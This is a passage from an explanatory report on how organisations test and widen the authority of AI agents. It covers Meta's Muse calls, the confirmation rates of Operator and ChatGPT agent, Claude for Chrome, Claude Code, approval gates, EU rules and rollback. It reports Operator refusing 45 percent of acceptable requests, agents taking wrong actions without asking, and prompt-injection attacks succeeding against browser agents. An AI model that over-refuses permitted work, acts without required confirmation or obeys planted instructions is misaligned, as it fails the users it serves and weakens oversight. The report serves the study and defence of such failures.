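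Employees objected to what the contractors could learn about them. One warned that Meta was "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers". Meta had announced the test internally and let employees opt out, but at least one tester found out only afterwards that a person had made the call. Koebler reports that this tester had shared information assuming that only the AI would use it. Another employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill, said the transcript showed the contractor making a racist reference.

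The vice-president acknowledged that Meta should not have started the test without proper disclosures, and said it had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive". He said the test was meant to gather feedback so that Meta could add safety and privacy protections before a public release.

By that account, the test worked, because the complaints came from employees rather than from the people who downloaded Muse 2.5 million times. But Meta could have learned without live calls that users should know who is phoning for them. Internal testing also still carries risk. In 2026, OpenAI paused limited internal use of a long-running model after incidents, and later restored it.

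The success rate would not have revealed the employees' complaints. The call with the racist reference could count as a success if the contractor got the cable bill reduced. The rate also doesn't show whether the contractors received only the information they needed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends passing on the original task word for word, which suits a clerk in the same company. But an outside caller booking a haircut needs only a name, a service and some possible times, and the rest of the conversation may be private.

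Before trying handovers to human callers again, Meta could test whether they expose users' private details. Staff could put an invented detail, such as a medical appointment, into each of 100 conversations that end in a request for a haircut, and count how many reach the human caller. Muse could also show users what the caller will see and ask their permission before each handover. If a third of users refuse, human callers can complete at most two-thirds of the failed calls.

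Google's earlier phone-calling system, Duplex, could recognise when it could not complete a task and signal a human operator. Shivam writes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that, for each new kind of task, experienced operators supervised the calls in real time until the system reached the required quality.

### Three agents that use a browser

A browser agent usually hands over to its user, so no stranger has to see the user's data. But this also means no trained reviewer checks the agent's work, so the user has to notice the request, understand it and spot any mistake.

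OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent that clicks, scrolls and types in its own browser. OpenAI called the release a research preview, an early version whose limits it expected to change with users' feedback. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented the successor, which could also run code and read connected accounts. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a trial of a Chrome browser extension that began in August 2025.

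| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | US customers on the Pro plan | Customers on the Pro, Plus and Team plans | 1,000 customers on the Max plan |
| Asks before | Submitting an order, sending an email and other significant actions | Purchases and other actions with real-world consequences | Publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data |
| User must take over or watch | Logins, payment details, work on email and financial sites | Logins, sending emails | No general rule, but the user controls access to each site |
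| Off limits | Banking transactions, high-stakes decisions | Bank transfers | Sites for financial services, adult content and pirated content |

OpenAI did not say how many users either release had. ChatGPT agent was available to far more kinds of customer than Operator, and Enterprise and Education customers got access on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes. But OpenAI limited Pro users to 400 messages a month and other paying users to 40. OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory of earlier conversations at launch.

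Anthropic asked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. These precautions made the pilot safer, but they also meant it could show little about how the agent behaves where failing to ask would do the most harm.

### Did the agents ask at the right moment?

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI gave the model 100 everyday tasks without its safeguards. It made 13 errors, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. The model sent an email to the wrong person, removed email labels in bulk twice, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication and ordered the wrong food. From this sample, the true rate of such errors could be about 2 to 11 percent.

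OpenAI then trained the model to ask before finishing actions of this kind. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories, it asked in an average of 92 percent of the cases that required confirmation (recall). OpenAI did not give the precision, which is the share of the model's requests for confirmation that were necessary.

OpenAI did measure unnecessary refusals. On a standard test, Operator refused 45 percent of the acceptable requests, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious. A similar figure for confirmations would show how often Operator asked users needless questions.

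Operator also had a separate monitor that paused the agent when a screen seemed to contain instructions planted by an attacker. In testing, it caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. If each screen carried that risk independently, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15 percent chance of a needless pause. The monitor's precision was 90 percent in the test but would probably be much lower in ordinary use, where few screens contain an attack. A live preview is a good way to measure the difference.

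During the preview, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o version of Operator with one based on its o3 model. It trained the new version on additional examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares both versions with the agent that succeeded them:

| Share of test cases | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
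| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

Confirmation recall hardly changed between the two versions of Operator and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI considers ChatGPT agent's 91.0 percent an underestimate, because many of the failures it counted were errors in the evaluation. ChatGPT agent also asked in 100 percent of tests that involved completing a financial transaction and 99.9 percent of those with a high-stakes message, so its misses were mainly in less serious cases. But it refused fewer account transfers than either version of Operator, another example of a replacement that is better overall but worse at stopping in one kind of case.

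OpenAI reported learning that many Operator users had asked it for work better suited to deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports, so the company combined the two in ChatGPT agent. The announcement of ChatGPT agent gives no figures on how often Operator asked users for confirmation, how often they declined, or how often it acted when it should have asked. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs people to a newer product called ChatGPT Work. OpenAI says users of that product can still answer questions and approve important actions.

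Before the Chrome pilot, Anthropic tested how well Claude resisted attempts to mislead it. In 123 test cases, the attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. Anthropic ran all its safety evaluations in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for fewer confirmations. The results don't show whether Claude asked at the right times, or whether a user would have stopped the attacks that still succeeded.

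Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, considered 11.2 percent a catastrophic failure rate and doubted that releasing such agents made sense without completely reliable protection (Willison, 2025). Anthropic also wanted the rate much closer to zero before making the extension widely available, but it set no number, so this condition was looser than a gate. It planned to widen access gradually and use what it learned in the pilot to improve its attack detectors and the permissions that users can set.

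Even 1,000 users would be enough to measure timing. Suppose each gave Claude ten tasks, and one task in five included an action that required confirmation. With the testers' permission, reviewers could read a random 500 of the 10,000 tasks and find about 100 such actions. If Claude had asked before 92 of them, its true recall would probably be between 85 and 96 percent. Companies may well have done reviews like this without publishing them.

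### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic has published more about Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses roughly 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It divides them into turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

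Asking more often on complex tasks could mean that an agent recognises when it is unsure, but an agent that asked at random steps would show the same pattern, because complex tasks tend to have more steps. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of these stops) or to get diagnostic information or test results (21 percent). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13 percent, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 percent, and to seek approval for an action in 11 percent. So most of these stops were requests for information or a preference, which users can't give through an approval button.

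Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. Experienced users also let Claude work without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and new users who approve each step have less reason to interrupt.

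In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction that Claude might have asked for, which suggests a missed escalation. With 9 percent of turns interrupted, these cases make up about 3 percent of all turns. But Claude could not have foreseen every correction, and the figure leaves out mistakes that the user didn't notice. Those could only be found by auditing a sample of the other turns.

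Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so the drop more likely reflects a real improvement than people paying less attention.

Claude classified the conversations in this study and judged which tasks succeeded, and privacy rules kept researchers from reading the conversations themselves. The data also come from one product used overwhelmingly for programming, where people can test the result. A user who asks an agent to compare insurance policies may not be able to tell when it should have asked her a question.

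### Do users read the request?

Operator's watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. This checks that the user is present, but they may still approve a request without reading it.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that only 13.6 percent of the testers caught it. In auto mode, Claude decides which actions may go ahead, and other safeguards monitor them before they run. Anthropic reports that this mode caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

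The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They also had no project of their own to lose, so a developer at work might read more carefully. Automation bias could explain some of the approvals, and boredom others. Anthropic has an interest in the result, which supports a feature the company sells. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of constant requests and that auto mode is the better solution. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

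The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's estimate that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user notices the problem. If Operator asks 92 percent of the time and users notice every error, the reduction is 92 percent. If they notice 80 percent of errors, it is 74 percent, and if they notice 13.6 percent, it is about 13 percent. Shoppers probably notice a larger share of errors than the paid testers did, since they see fewer requests and know what they wanted to buy, and a preview could have measured how much larger.

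Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, so the change in when the agent stops and asks reached more users each time. Anthropic offered it to Team customers as a research preview in March, and all users could choose it by 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From 14 August, it was the default for new sessions on most plans. Anthropic had already argued in its study of usage data that requiring people to approve every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

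The experiment supports that argument for routine commands, but the argument is weaker for mistakes about what the user wanted. An automatic check could let through an email to the wrong person or a medication reminder on the wrong date, because neither looks dangerous. Often only the user can spot such a mistake, and a company could use a limited release to test whether users do. With testers' consent, it could change the recipient in a few draft emails, block those emails from being sent, and count how many testers notice the change before they approve.

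## Who decides that the agent may do more, and what rules apply?

The organisation that runs an agent usually decides whether the agent may do more. Before the limited live stage begins, it should choose who will decide and what evidence that person needs. Few public rules cover this decision. European Union law sets binding conditions for live tests of high-risk AI systems, but a refund agent would normally fall outside them. Britain runs a voluntary scheme for financial firms, and Singapore only gives advice.

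### How a gate works

A complete gate specifies the evidence required, who decides, what more the agent may do if it passes, and which events pause or end the stage early. If the organisation leaves any of these undecided, people will decide it after they have seen the results and spent money on the agent. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for instance, fixed the number of patients in each phase but set no pass mark.

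Most of the required results are thresholds, which permit some failures. The shop might accept some unneeded escalations as long as precision is at least 50 percent. A hard condition permits no failures, and good results elsewhere can't make up for a breach. If the agent sends one customer's address to another customer, it fails, even if it saved the shop £30,000 that month.

Combining all the results into one score removes this protection. Suppose the shop gives up to 70 points for savings and up to 30 for staying within permissions, with a pass mark of 75. An agent with full marks for savings would pass with only 10 of the 30 points for permissions. A hard condition therefore has to be checked separately from the score.

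Hard conditions work best for things that ordinary software can block, such as payments above a limit. A condition that depends on the agent's judgement gets harder to meet as the stage gets longer, because the agent handles more cases. An agent that misses one injury complaint in 500 has a 16 percent chance of missing at least one of 90 complaints, but will almost certainly miss at least one of 3,000. It makes sense to have only a few hard conditions, and to send the cases they cover straight to a person where possible.

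### A gate for the refund agent

After six weeks of serving one customer in twenty, the shop could use this gate to decide whether the agent may serve one in five:

| Part of the gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named version of the agent, damaged goods only, payments of up to £100 |
| Evidence | About 10,000 cases. Clerks who can't see what the agent did read 1,000 random kept cases, every kept case that mentions a burn, shock, smoke or hospital, and 60 planted injury complaints |
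| Thresholds | Recall of at least 75 percent, even at the low end of its 95 percent range |
| | Precision of at least 50 percent |
| | A person's first reply within four hours in nine out of ten escalated cases |
| | Repeat contacts no more than 2 percentage points above the rate for similar customers served by clerks |
| Hard conditions | No payment above £100, no action outside the agent's permissions, and no injury complaint, real or planted, that the agent kept |
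| Who decides | The head of customer service, in writing. The product safety manager can veto a pass. The team that built the agent gives evidence but has no vote |
| Pass | One customer in five for another six weeks, with the same £100 limit |
| Inconclusive | One customer in twenty for six more weeks, once only |
| Fail | Shadow mode until a corrected version is ready for a new stage |
| Pause at once | A breach of a hard condition, or more than 20 escalated cases that have waited over four hours |
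| End the stage | A second breach of the same hard condition, or a serious injury that the agent could have helped to prevent |

The shop's first stage would not have passed. The agent's precision of 60 percent was high enough, but its recall could have been as low as 61 percent, so the result was inconclusive. If the clerks had read 1,000 kept cases instead of 300 and found 12 missed escalations, recall would have been about 85 percent, with a range of 76 to 91, and the agent would have met this threshold. At three minutes a case, reading another 700 cases would take 35 hours.

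The injury complaints are a bigger problem. If the agent missed 18 of 30, as in the earlier example, it fails regardless of its recall. In practice, the shop would have paused the stage when it found the first missed complaint.

An agent that passes can serve more customers, but raising its payment limit requires a separate gate. If the result is inconclusive, a second test gives the agent another chance to pass by luck, so the shop should require a stricter range for that test.

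### What vendors and lawyers recommend

Amazon's guidance for companies that build agents with its cloud services divides an agent's life into five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated (due for retirement) and decommissioned. Amazon recommends explicit criteria and approvals for each move between stages, and a named owner who is accountable for the agent until it is retired. Customers set any numerical thresholds in the criteria themselves.

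The companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, recommends automatically blocking a new version that fails to meet thresholds for how often it completes its task, makes things up and chooses the right tool. None of these thresholds covers missed escalations, so the shop would have to add one. AWS suggests basing the thresholds on current performance at first and tightening them later. That can stop an agent from getting worse, but if the current version misses a quarter of the cases it should hand over, a new version that misses just as many could still pass.

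AWS also presents daily releases as a goal. If the shop released daily, each version of its agent would handle only about 240 cases in the limited stage before the next one replaced it. Even if a version had no failures in those cases, its true failure rate could be over 1 percent. Daily releases may suit small corrections, but they provide little evidence for giving an agent more authority.

In its advice on pilots, GitLab recommends requiring more proof when an agent can do more damage. Its staff handbook applies a similar idea to new AI features. The *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* sort features by risk and by the team's confidence in their output, and hold some back from general release until confidence improves. They suggest having at least 10 outside users check the output and building a set of at least 100 test prompts. Even if a feature passed 100 prompts without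 a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

GitLab's *AI Section Product Development Flow* also separates reversible product decisions from irreversible ones. Staff can go ahead with a reversible decision and notify the relevant reviewers, but an irreversible one has to wait for a review, which lasts 48 hours in the lower-risk tier. These rules cover decisions by GitLab's staff, not actions by agents. The distinction is less clear for the refund agent, because the shop can change a payment limit back in seconds but may never recover the money paid out.

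Both companies sell tools for this work, and neither guide reports whether teams that follow it have fewer failures. In advice for buyers on Mondaq, lawyers compare a pilot to vetting a potential employee and say that full deployment should never follow automatically. The contract can forbid the vendor to expand the agent's tasks, access or autonomy without the buyer's written approval. It should also specify who evaluates the agent and how to treat excluded or failed transactions. But the lawyers warn that contract terms mostly determine who pays for a failure and don't prevent it, so the buyer still has to test whether the limits and the off switch work.

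### Which public rules are binding?

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. The adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, requires a written test plan and approval from the national authority that enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.

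The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. The shop's plan to spend eight months collecting enough urgent cases would need an extension if Article 60 applied. Participants must give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and can ask the company to delete their data.

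Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The company must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the risk. If it can't reduce the risk, it must suspend or end the test. It is also liable for any damage it causes. Article 60 sets no pass mark for accuracy or escalation. It governs how a company runs the test, while other articles set requirements for the finished system.

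Article 60 originally covered only systems listed in Annex III. *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, gives examples such as biometrics, education and employment. An agent that ranks job applicants could be covered, but an ordinary refund agent would not. Annex III also includes emotion recognition from biometric data. If the shop adds a phone service, an escalation trigger that detects distress in a caller's voice might therefore count as high-risk, even though one that reads typed complaints does not.

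The amendments of July 2026 widened the scope of live testing but left the consent rule and the time limit in Article 60 unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends Article 60 to high-risk AI in another group of regulated products, which includes medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow similar tests for products such as machinery. It repeats most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but leaves out the requirement that decisions be reversible, possibly because nobody can undo a movement a machine has already made. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems start later, in December 2027 for those in Annex III.

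Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs AI Live Testing. Firms apply to join, so the scheme doesn't require others to test this way. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about 5 to 10 firms each. The first included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and some firms in the second are testing payments by agents (Financial Reporter, *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*). The second group began in April 2026. The FCA (2026) expects to publish an evaluation of the scheme in the first quarter of 2027, and a report on good and poor practice before then. Until the evaluation is published, the scheme shows that a regulator is willing to work with firms during live tests, but not whether this makes their agents safer.

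Singapore's framework for agentic AI, from January 2026, covers agents in any industry. It advises organisations to roll agents out gradually and at first to limit which users or features have access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary, *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The government updated the framework in May. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

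### Should customers know, and may they refuse?

The case for asking customers is that they bear some of the risk of a test that mainly benefits the company. A customer who knows about the test can read the agent's answer more carefully or ask for a clerk. She may also want to withhold some details, a concern Meta's testers shared.

On the other side, shops routinely change their procedures and assign new clerks to refunds without asking customers for consent. Asking can also distort the results. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 customers refuse, including half of the 780 whose cases need a person. Among the remaining 8,000, only 4.9 percent of cases need a person, instead of 7.8 percent. If the shop staffed for the lower rate and later gave the agent to everyone, it would have too few clerks. The EU law allows a law enforcement test to go ahead without consent if asking would make the test impossible,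 but the test must not harm the people involved.

The objection about distorted results is strong only if customers lose the choice after rollout. If they will always be able to choose a clerk, a test that offers the same choice gives a better picture of normal use. For small refunds, the shop could tell all customers about the test, let them switch to a clerk, and compare the cases of those who switch with the rest. But the choice has to be real. If the agent replies at once and the clerks take two days, many customers will accept the agent because they need the money.

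Formal consent makes more sense where a mistake could cause serious harm or be hard to undo. Even then, it protects only the people who are asked. The patient whose ambulance waited behind a stopped Waymo had no chance to refuse, so protecting bystanders depends on the limits set on the test. Other laws may require a company to tell customers they are dealing with an AI, even when it doesn't need their consent to a test.

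### Should the builders judge their own agent?

The people who built an agent know best how it fails. They can often tell whether a wrong answer came from the model, a broken tool or a mistake in the test, like the one in Nubank's automatic judge. Outsiders need time to learn this, and they may be too cautious because they get blamed if the agent harms someone but not if customers wait another six months for a useful service.

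But builders want their agent to pass, and many small choices in an evaluation can help it do so without anyone lying. If the builders persuaded the clerks to exclude three of the six missed escalations in the shop's first audit as "ambiguous", estimated recall would rise from 77 to 87 percent although the agent hadn't changed. Each exclusion might sound reasonable, especially to someone who has worked on the agent for a year. Doctronic's reliance on its own doctors raises a similar concern.

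The head of customer service decides whether the agent may do more, since her department deals with both the agent's mistakes and the delays if it stays limited. The shop can still use the builders' knowledge without letting them decide. Clerks outside the builders' team judge the cases before anyone calculates the result. The builders then explain the errors and may dispute a judgement, but another clerk settles the dispute without knowing who raised it or which answer would help the agent pass.

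Outside help can begin before the final decision. GitLab's *The AI questions nobody asks until it's too late*, a vendor's post, recommends involving the people responsible for legal, compliance and security questions before a pilot begins. In the FCA's scheme, an outside company, Advai, helps firms assess their systems, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. A shop with three employees may not be able to afford such help, but it can still write down in advance its rules for excluding cases and keep the excluded cases for somebody else to check.

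### Taking authority back

An agent that passed its gate can get worse, or the work can change around it. The shop therefore needs to decide in advance when to reduce the agent's authority, and by how much:

| Signal after rollout | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment above £100 goes through | Block all payments until the shop knows why |
| Recall in the monthly audit falls clearly below 75 percent | Return to one customer in twenty |
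| The share of planted errors that clerks catch falls from 80 to 50 percent | Lower the payment limit until the audits are reliable again |
| Customers dispute twice as many payments with their banks | Require approval for payments while clerks read the disputed cases |
| The escalation rate halves although the mix of cases is the same | Read extra kept cases that week |
| Too many handed-over cases wait more than four hours | Stop giving the agent new cases |
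| The shop changes the model or the order database | Return to shadow mode, then a canary release |

It should be easier to reduce the agent's authority than to restore it. For example, any clerk on duty could pause the agent's payments, but only the head of customer service could allow them again. A needless pause delays some customers by an afternoon, while a fault can affect hundreds of cases before staff can meet to discuss it. AWS recommends alarms that automatically restore the previous version when quality falls too far. These alarms can react quickly to tool errors, but the shop still needs its audits to find missed escalations.

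Restoring old software is often simple because the old code is still there. AWS expects an automated system to do it within minutes, and recommends practising before an emergency. But restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. Agents approve refunds, trigger payments and move data between systems, as PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* points out, so their mistakes have effects outside the software.

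Suppose the agent now serves one customer in five, which is about 950 cases a day. A faulty update makes it pay £60 too much in 5 percent of them, and the shop notices after two days. The shop can restore the old version in five minutes, but by then the agent has made about 95 overpayments totalling £5,700. The shop has to find them, decide which to reclaim and write to the customers, some of whom will have spent the money. If the agent told a customer to throw away a faulty coffee machine, she can't get it back.

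Missed escalations are even harder to correct, because there may be no payment or message to reverse. The shop has to search closed cases for customers who should have heard from a person, which detailed logs make possible. The lawyers on Mondaq want these logs to include the agent's attempted and completed actions, with the inputs, tools, approvals, times, errors and retries.

Stopping the agent can cause errors too. If the shop removes the agent's permissions after the agent has paid a refund but before it has marked the order as refunded, a clerk may pay the customer again. If the shop goes back to the old version of the agent, that version may misread conversations the new one left unfinished, or fail because the order database has changed since it last ran.

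A rollback drill should therefore test how well staff can repair the agent's mistakes, as well as whether the software can be restored. The shop could put 20 wrong refunds and 5 missed injury complaints into a copy of its systems, restore the previous version, and time how long the clerks take to find all 25 and correct what they can. If that takes three days, the daily cap on payments must be low enough that the shop can afford three days of mistakes.
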